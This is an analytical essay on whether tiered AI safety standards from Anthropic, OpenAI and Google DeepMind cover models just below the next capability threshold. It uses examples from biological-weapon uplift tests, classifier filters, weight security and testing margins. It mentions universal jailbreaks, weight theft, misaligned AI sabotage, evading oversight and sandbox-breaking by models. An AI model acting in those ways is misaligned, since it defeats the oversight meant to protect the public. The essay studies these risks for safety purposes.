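# Are AI Safety Standards Adequate for Models Just Below the Next Capability Tier?

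## Capability tiers and the safeguards attached to them

AI safety standards are sets of safeguards that a developer applies to a model. The more a model could help cause a catastrophe, the stronger the safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable models, each divide capability into tiers. They test a new model, decide which tier it belongs to and apply the safeguards for that tier. A near-threshold model is one that its developer judges to be below the next tier, but close enough that ordinary test error or a short period of progress could put it in that tier.

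Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was a model of this kind. Anthropic's rules then included a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case, which identifies the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has dealt with them. On February 10 Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. Anthropic therefore released the model under the lower tier's safeguards. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, because it did not want to rely on this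 judgment alone.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The core rule in each is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further with it.

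Setting a capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. For example, many people who might want a biological weapon lack the know-how, and a model that supplied it would remove that obstacle. What a model adds to what a person could do without it is called uplift. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then setting the threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for that harm to follow.

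Google's "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a threshold. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time to bring out its full abilities, a practice called elicitation. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or a material gain in performance, and the change could undermine the earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

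The "then" half of the rule is the safety standard, which consists of deployment safeguards and security safeguards. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by people with access to the model. They include training the model to refuse, screening questions and answers with classifiers, checking who users are, and closing abusive accounts. Security safeguards are meant to prevent theft of the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model. Security matters as much as the deployment safeguards because a thief who has the weights can remove the trained refusals. Developers often refer to a security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of the attacker that the defences should stop.

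The last step is a decision, usually about release, though it can also be about internal use or training. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training could begin.

Much of the argument about near-threshold models depends on one clause in Google's decision rule. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the defined levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Google's reason is that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. Anthropic's 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3, the stronger of the two standards it has used),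 it explained that the standard applied both to models that had reached a threshold and to models it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Doubt was therefore enough to bring in the stronger safeguards, whereas a model near the line under Google's rule gets further analysis and a response plan that may or may not include them.

### Thresholds of capability, risk and compute

People use the word "threshold" for three different quantities, and arguments about near-threshold models go wrong when they mix them up.

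A capability threshold describes something a model can do. One example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm may be, given how severe it is. A numerical threshold might allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Developers' own thresholds are less precise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Google now asks whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, but gives no figure for that level.

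A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing that went into a model. In October 2024, Anthropic decided to repeat its full tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute is the raw amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. Anthropic's current policy has no such trigger. Compute is easy to measure and known in advance, so it is a sensible signal for when to test, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

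Developers use capability as a proxy for risk because testers can measure it before release. The proxy is only as good as the assumption that every model below the threshold is safe enough under the lower tier's safeguards. Risk also depends on factors that testing the model cannot reveal. Google's list of these includes how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse before, and whether other companies already offer something equally capable with weaker protection.

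### The ladders in force in late 2026

Anthropic's current thresholds come from version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) found that this was still the newest edition on September 23, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, follows the same scheme. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, dated April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it in August, but *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026), from October 27, still uses the April 2025 definition of the Critical level.

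Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) marks the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1, Google added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a risk of "significant but not severe" harm.

| Risk area | Developer and level | What a model at this level can do | Are its safeguards specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons (Google adds radiological and nuclear) | Anthropic: non-novel weapons production | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential | Yes, the ASL-3 protections |
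| | Anthropic: novel weapons production | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | In part: at least ASL-3 strength, over more kinds of use |
| | OpenAI: High | Help a novice with basic training to create a known threat | Yes |
| | OpenAI: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of one unaided | No; development halts until OpenAI specifies them |
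| | Google: CBRN uplift TCL | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | A process for choosing them; no security level |
| | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; deployment safeguards chosen for each model |
| Cyber attack | OpenAI: High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Yes |
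| | OpenAI: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems with no human involved, or run a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal | Not in the framework; OpenAI set some out for its first such model in September 2026 |
| | Google: cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Security level 2+; deployment safeguards chosen for each model |
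| Manipulation | Google: harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable result | Security level 2+; deployment safeguards chosen for each model |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI: High | Serve every researcher as a capable mid-career engineering assistant | Yes, for security |
| | OpenAI: Critical | Fully automate AI research, or cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth | No; development halts until OpenAI specifies them |
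| | Anthropic: automated R&D | Replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress | In part: a list of plans, with no guarantee of safety |
| | Google: ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates (and has been used to do so) | Security level 3; deployment safeguards chosen for each model |
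| | Google: ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt |
| Models acting against their operators | Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | No fixed list; Anthropic describes its monitoring and the remaining risk in periodic Risk Reports |
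| | Google: stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understand its own situation and evade basic oversight, so that Google cannot rule out serious loss of human control | Periodic risk assessments; further safeguards if these call for them |

"ASL-3" and "High" are not directly comparable, because ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, whereas High and Critical are levels of capability. The baselines also differ. Google measures uplift in its misuse areas against a world with no generative AI, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023. Coverage of cyber risk has gaps too, since Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold and Google's has only one.

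The safeguards in the last column get vaguer as the capabilities get more dangerous. Anthropic explains that it found a fixed list of controls for future capabilities too rigid, and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument must cover. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Google writes that it cannot always foresee the right measures for models beyond the current frontier and may decide on them when a model reaches the capability level. Google's security levels are also recommendations, and it may accept weaker security if it judges that adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the tracked levels and the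 stronger security but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

This matters more now that models are reaching the upper tiers. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a November 10 filing for its stock market listing that it had met its automated research threshold.

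### The middle of a tier and its top

For a model in the middle of a tier, the if-then rule works more or less as its designers intended. The model's classification remains correct even if the tests are somewhat off, outside users get a little more out of the model than the testers did, and an update improves it slightly.

Near the top of a tier, a small testing error can put a model in the wrong tier. Suppose that test scores scatter around a model's true ability in a bell curve, and that the testers know nothing else about the model. If a model scores three standard deviations below the threshold, the chance that its true ability is above the threshold is about 0.1 percent. If it scores half a standard deviation below, the chance is about 31 percent. Both models would be recorded as "threshold not reached" and, by default, get the same safeguards. No developer has a scale this tidy, and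 real scores are probably more often too low than too high, since testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, is an example of a model near the top of its tier. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. According to the model card, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyber attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable in this area and also reached the alert threshold, but neither model was judged to have reached the critical level. The card also mentions continuing cyber safeguards.

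Even perfect tests would leave a second problem, because safeguards increase in steps while capability increases gradually. At Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, the recommended argument must show that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the higher threshold, it must hold even for well-resourced and well-staffed groups. A model just below the higher threshold may help such a group almost as much as a model just above it, but the argument for the lower tier need not cover that group.

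The first question is whether safeguards designed for the threats at the bottom of a tier still hold for a model at its top. The second is where to set the boundary, and how far below it a developer should act, when tests are imprecise and models improve between them. The third comes from the vague entries in the table. A developer in doubt can apply the next tier's safeguards early, which is called precautionary activation, but only if it has already worked out what those safeguards are. The question is what it should have to do if it has not.

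## Whether safeguards built for one tier cover the models at its top

The argument that a safety standard becomes less adequate towards the top of its tier rests on three premises: danger rises gradually with capability, the safeguards stay the same across the tier, and they stop about the same share of misuse for every model in it. If all three are true, residual risk (the expected harm that remains despite the safeguards) is highest for the model just below the next threshold. A standard then covers its tier only if its designers planned for that model. They may well have planned for the first model to enter the tier, since that was the one about to be released.

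Suppose, for illustration, that a model at the bottom of a tier would cause 1 unit of expected harm a year without safeguards, and a model at the top would cause 10. If the tier's required safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm from every model in the tier, the residual risk rises from 0.1 units at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a developer that accepts a residual risk of up to 0.3, the safeguards are adequate only for models that would cause 3 units or less without them. Models above that level exceed the developer's limit even though they comply with the tier's standard.

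In symbols, if H is the unprotected harm, s the share that the safeguards stop and L the limit, then residual risk is H × (1 − s). The standard is adequate as long as s is at least 1 − L/H. With L at 0.3, this gives:

| Unprotected harm (H) | Residual risk if safeguards stop 90% | Share they must stop to stay within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of the tier) | 0.1 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 94% |
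| 8 | 0.8 | about 96% |
| 10 (top of the tier) | 1.0 | 97% |

The step from 90 to 97 percent is larger than it looks, because the share of harm that gets through has to fall from 10 percent to 3. The higher figure is also harder to prove. If testers' attacks on the safeguards are independent and all fail, they need 29 attempts to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten would succeed, and 99 to be equally confident that fewer than three in a hundred would. Real attackers learn from their failures, so real testers would need more attempts.

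In the example, a developer that can only manage 90 percent could instead end the tier at 3 and require stronger safeguards above it. Where a boundary belongs therefore depends partly on how good the safeguards below it are. Developers do not state their limits as numbers, so outsiders cannot run this calculation for a real model, but the example shows which quantities to estimate.

### Where the premises are weak

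The danger from a model can rise sharply even if its abilities improve steadily. Making a weapon takes a series of stages, and failure at any one of them ends the project. If there are five stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per stage, it succeeds 33 percent of the time, and at 90 percent, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. A model that improves steadily at every stage would therefore add little danger for a long time and then a great deal. Much of that increase could fall in the upper part of a tier, which strengthens the argument that safeguards built for the tier may not cover the models at its top.

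A standard that suffices at the bottom of a tier also suffices at the top if one stage of causing harm requires a rare expert whom no model below the next threshold can replace. Help with the other stages then adds almost nothing, so the harm a model could do without safeguards stays flat across the tier and jumps at the threshold. This holds only if the developer set the threshold exactly where the jump occurs. If the jump comes earlier, the tier contains models far more dangerous than its safeguards were designed for.

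The assumption that safeguards stay fixed fits the written rules better than it fits developers' practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections, and Google chooses deployment safeguards for each model. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3, it described how it could improve its safeguards. Staff find a way users get past them, generate synthetic examples that resemble it, and train a new filter on those examples. A developer that repeats this process can keep residual risk constant as its models improve. In the hypothetical tier, where unprotected harm rises tenfold, the developer would have to cut the share of harm that gets through its safeguards to a tenth of its original level.

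Developers decide whether to make improvements of this kind, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a provision for a model "just barely below the threshold". The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures were in place. This would slow the approach to the threshold, but the provision did not require extra protection for the model already in use.

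The share of misuse that safeguards stop may change as models improve. People can use a more capable model to look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and each failure gives an attacker access to greater capabilities. But developers also use models to generate training data for their filters and to search usage records for signs of abuse, so safeguards can improve too. Residual risk falls within a tier only if these improvements shrink the share of misuse that gets through proportionally faster than the potential harm without safeguards grows. A developer would have to measure this again for every new model and could not rely on a result from the bottom of the tier to judge a model at the top.

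The best reason not to build every standard for the top of its tier is that stricter safeguards block more legitimate use. Dangerous requests are rare, so even when a filter is accurate, the requests it blocks are mostly harmless. If ten out of a million biology questions are dangerous, a filter that catches 97 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1 percent of the rest will block about ten dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones. Using this filter on a model at the bottom of the tier, where a less strict one would be enough, would turn away thousands of researchers and students for little gain.

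This objection has less force against security safeguards. Stronger protection of the model's weights costs the developer money and slows its staff, but it does not block anyone's question about a vaccine. A developer can also avoid blocking legitimate users without weakening the standard for everyone, for example by giving the full model only to users it has vetted. Anthropic did this for biology in June 2026. It put extra filters on the general version of its new model and began to open the full version to vetted users, but it did not change its security standard.

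### What ASL-3 protects against

The deployment half of ASL-3 has a narrow purpose, which Anthropic describes as stopping the model from assisting with extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons where this adds to what people could do without language models. The main concern is the universal jailbreak, a method that consistently gets past the safeguards and so lets an attacker obtain a long chain of useful answers. ASL-3 is not meant to prevent jailbreaks that work only in particular cases, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

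To meet the standard, Anthropic needs several layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. The central layer is a set of classifiers, separate models that read questions and answers in real time and block the harmful ones. The other layers are slower checks on past conversations, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and a process for fixing weaknesses quickly. Anthropic also required red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The tests had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that made them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools would.

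This fits an attacker with little training, who needs help at every stage and therefore needs a jailbreak that keeps working. It fits a team of experts less well, because they can do most of the work themselves and may need help at only a few difficult points. A partial failure of the safeguards could therefore help them a lot. The Anthropic documents do not make this comparison, but it follows from the kinds of jailbreak that the standard covers.

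The security half is about theft of the weights. The 2025 policy called for protection against hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop entirely new methods of attack. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls in support of the standard, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and limits on outgoing data that make it slow to copy something as large as a model.

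Anthropic narrowed the standard's protection against employees on May 14, 2025, the same month it first activated the standard. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and every "sophisticated insider", defined as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or the right to request temporary access. Anthropic therefore did not promise to protect the weights against the people best placed to take them. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, the employees without such access, who made up most of the staff.

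Anthropic's reasons for these exclusions matter more for a near-threshold model than the exclusions themselves. It excluded the strongest attackers because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". It excluded sophisticated insiders because the danger at the lower threshold comes from many people having access to an unguarded model. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its current policy that such access is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model do not change the risk much.

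Both reasons for the exclusions are sound if a model helps novices but does little for experts. They no longer hold if it gives real help to a well-funded team of specialists, because one such team with one stolen copy would be enough to cause serious harm. A model can start giving experts that help before it reaches the next threshold.

In the invented tier, suppose 6 of the 10 units of unprotected harm at the top come from novices and small groups, and 4 from well-funded expert teams, which got almost no help from models lower in the tier. If the safeguards stop 97 percent of the harm from the novices and small groups and half of the harm from the expert teams, residual risk is 0.18 + 2.0, or about 2.2, which is seven times the limit. The overall share of harm stopped has dropped to 78 percent, even though nobody has weakened the safeguards.

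### The two weapons thresholds

Anthropic calls its lower weapons threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons that already exist. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a June 9 report on the model's tests and risks, that it is hard to be fully confident that any model meets this threshold. The company still treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and gives them the ASL-3 protections.

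CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it only if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop one. Anthropic defines most of the terms. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The user is a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The experts are world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The model must enable the team to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of these experts.

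This wording dates from May 26, 2026, when version 3.3 of the policy took effect. Anthropic said it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise and leaves out other ways the model could contribute to a novel weapon.

The 2025 policy shows what such other ways might be. Its higher weapons threshold, then called CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, such as designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the May revision replaced a later text. A model that made an expert team much faster could have met the 2025 description, but to meet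 the present one it has to make an expert unnecessary.

A threshold based on whether a model can substitute for experts leaves a wide range below it, where models can give more and more help to the most dangerous users without reaching the next tier. Mythos 5 fell in that range two weeks after the revision took effect. The case for this narrower test is that almost any good research tool speeds up experts, and developers would learn little about when to act from a threshold that every capable model crosses. Scarce expertise is also a plausible reason such weapons are rare.

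### How Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

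The two statements are compatible because one is about helping experts and the other is about replacing them. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. It also thought the model was too weak at open-ended invention, and at recovering from serious errors, to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But the company added that such replacement might now be possible "in a few areas", and that it considered the model to be near the threshold.

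Its strongest evidence of CB-2 ability came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

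Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is suggestive, but with only six teams, chance could easily have hidden a modest remaining advantage for the specialists. The figure for time saved also came from the graders' estimates, not a comparison group. The task was only to write a plan, in a field where the goal was to help.

Other tests gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had Mythos 5 design RNA sequences and predict their behaviour, a task for which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had scores from 57 skilled people. The model's average score beat three quarters of them on design and nine tenths on prediction. In a chemistry trial, people who used the model did considerably better than a group with only the internet, but the groups were small, with seven and three members respectively. Outside experts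 who acted as attackers described Mythos 5 as the strongest model they had assessed.

Most of the evidence on the other side came from the human trials. Five teams of three people tried to build a complete catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but expert reviewers found at least one critical gap in every plan. The reviewers also found that the model reliably recombined published knowledge but seldom produced anything they considered new. It generally proposed elaborate designs instead of simpler ones that were more likely to work. It also tended to follow the user's plan without questioning it, and sometimes carried out instructions even after identifying flaws in them.

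This is the pattern one would expect if danger increased partly in steps. The model helped a lot with many stages, but the stages it could not handle kept the whole project from succeeding. This is reassuring only to the extent that the weaknesses last. Anthropic expected that better prompting and software could probably remove some of them, including invented citations and a tendency to lose track of requirements over long sessions. It considered weak inventiveness and poor strategic judgment more fundamental. It also could not test in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work, so its assessment could be wrong in either direction.

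### The safeguards that Mythos 5 got

Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict access to advanced biological research, though a model below CB-2 would have received only the ASL-3 protections if Anthropic had followed the tier system mechanically. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Vetted users with beneficial projects could apply for access to the full biological abilities of Mythos 5.

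The arrangement limits the harm from a model at the top of the tier by giving most people a less capable model whenever the subject is risky. The 2025 policy had already listed switching to a less capable model in one domain among the temporary measures a company could use until it met a required standard. The protection depends on which model takes over. By November the substitute for biology was Opus 5, so the level of help available to everyone had risen along with the frontier.

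The new classifiers also closely resemble the protections Anthropic plans for models that cross CB-2. Anthropic says it will then apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. A good part of the next tier's deployment plan was therefore already in place for Fable 5, so the finding that the model fell short of CB-2 made less practical difference to its deployment than it might seem.

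Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security controls for Mythos 5. For models at CB-2, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to hold against well-resourced attackers, but it does not include that level in its own plan for the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unsafeguarded biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights.

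Anthropic gave several reasons for going ahead. It did not believe that such actors were making this a priority or that the risk was higher than for other models already on the market, and it was working on better protection. It concluded that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons was low, though higher than for any of its earlier models and with significant uncertainty. The comparison with other models is relevant to how much difference Anthropic's release makes, but it does not lower the expected harm if a state takes the model.

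By Anthropic's own account, therefore, the 2025 reason for leaving the strongest attackers out of ASL-3 no longer applied. Testing was supposed to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm, but tests of Mythos 5 indicated that it could. For biological weapons, this is the clearest case so far of a standard that does not cover the most capable models in its tier. The weakness is in the security standard, which Anthropic left unchanged, and much less in the deployment safeguards, where it voluntarily went beyond what the standard required.

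### How much the newer models add

Three months later, on September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again placed the model above CB-1 and short of CB-2, with some uncertainty. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards as for Fable 5. MCNAIR published an outside review of that decision, in which the reviewers objected that the judgment relied on only a few human experts. They encouraged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments. The most recent automated CB-2 test they knew of dated from May.

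Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from a new exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The estimate for Opus 5.5, a less capable model from September, was 8.4 days.

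By this measure, help increased considerably between two releases less than two months apart. Other results from the exercise support Anthropic's decision. The highest-rated report came from a team with an expert in the field, unlike in June, when generalists did best. No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. The June exercise used a different problem, so its much larger estimates of time saved do not form a trend with these.

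Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he asked what kind of higher number would have put it over. He also doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Without an answer to his question, the tier has no fixed upper limit. The company can see that each model helps more than the last, but it has to decide each time whether the help has become substitution. Three successive models near the top of the tier have gone into use in five months, so it is hard to dismiss the top as a brief stage.

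The evidence is weaker still for novices, the group ASL-3 was mainly built to guard against. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.22. On two long planning tasks, it scored 0.77 and 0.91; the company considers 0.80 notable. These tests measure what the model knows and can plan, but not whether an untrained person could carry out the lab work with its help.

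Only a laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps novices. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in February 2026, but they used models from mid-2025, which are several generations older than Mythos 5.2. The trial's results therefore come from lower in the tier, and applying them to models at the top would assume that help to novices has not changed since then, which is the point in dispute.

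### How much the safeguards stop

The most visible change to safeguards since June has been a loosening. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that favored broad coverage over precision so that it could release the model sooner, and said it would make them more precise later. On August 7, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent. Work with both good and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology, remained off limits.

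Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further reduction of about 40 percent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If the two figures are comparable and little changed in between, the filters now stop roughly a tenth of what they stopped at launch. They still block most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) points to a recently expanded verification programme for biomedical research organisations that need more access.

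Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, and this may well be true. Almost all blocked requests are harmless, so a more precise filter can block far fewer requests and still catch the same dangerous ones. But carelessly loosening the filter would reduce blocks just as much. The number of blocks mainly reflects how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, so distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the share of real misuse that the filters catch with the current model behind them.

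Filters also protect only the traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to the company's August Risk Report, the classifiers did not run on contractor traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, according to a summary by Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The Risk Report rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

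The lapse probably added less risk than the number of chats suggests, because contractors are not a random sample of the people who might want a weapon. But it shows why a filter's catch rate in the laboratory overstates how much misuse the whole system stops. A filter that catches 97 percent of misuse in the traffic it checks, but checks only 95 percent of traffic, catches about 92 percent overall. At that rate, a model in the invented tier exceeds the limit once its unprotected harm passes 4, well below the top of the tier.

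To find such weaknesses before attackers do, Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. This goal is part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims on which the company grades its own progress. Anthropic's current policy summarises the goal among its plans for the automated research threshold, although the filters the red team would test already protect models near CB-2. The policy describes Roadmap goals as targets, not hard commitments.

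Reaching the goal would be good evidence about the attackers ASL-3 was designed for, since bounty hunters are mostly individuals and small groups with limited time. It would be weaker evidence about a state programme or a well-funded expert team, which can spend far more on a single attempt and does not need a bounty. The newest models give these users the most worrying kind of help. A test of the safeguards at the top of the tier would have to include people with comparable skill and resources, and cover theft of the weights as well as misuse through the product.

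## How far below a threshold the warning must come

A developer that waits until a test shows a model has reached a threshold will probably be late with the stronger safeguards. The test may understate the model's ability, a better model may already be in training, and new safeguards can take months to build. The safety margin is the distance between the test result at which the developer acts and the threshold. It is large enough if the developer can finish its preparations before any of its models crosses the threshold.

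### What the margin has to cover

The margin has to cover errors in the tests, abilities that better elicitation would have revealed, progress before the next test, and progress while the developer builds the next safeguards. All four can affect the same model, so the margin has to be large enough for their combined effect.

Effective compute gives them a common scale. Gains on this scale multiply, which leads to the condition:

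M ≥ E × U × G^(t + b)

M is the margin, E is the largest plausible test error, and U is what better elicitation would add, each as a multiple of effective compute. G is the growth in effective compute over a year. t is the longest wait until the next test gives a result, and b is the time the developer needs to build the safeguards, both in years.

Suppose test error could hide a factor of 1.5, better elicitation would add a factor of 2, and effective compute grows 15x a year. A developer that tests every six months and needs another six months to build safeguards then needs a margin of 1.5 × 2 × 15, or 45x. If it has the safeguards ready in advance, about 12x is enough. If it also tests every three months, the figure drops to just under 6x. Most of the 45x margin covers compute growth between tests and while safeguards are being built, and the developer can shorten both periods by testing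 more often and preparing earlier.

Pausing training when the warning comes also removes b from the condition, because the developer produces no stronger model in the meantime. Pausing does not help with models already in use.

### Abilities that testers miss

U is the hardest term to estimate, since nobody knows what a better tester would have found. Testers often make too few attempts. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time looks weak if testers try only once. But a user who can recognise a correct answer and tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one, if the attempts are independent.

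In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Omitting these techniques would generally make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic estimated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and it began to track such gaps.

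Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also hide its abilities. Anthropic therefore decided in its October 2024 policy to test versions without such training, and to allow for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Under the 2023 policy, a model had instead counted as dangerous if someone could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1 percent of the model's training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that limit was $1 million.

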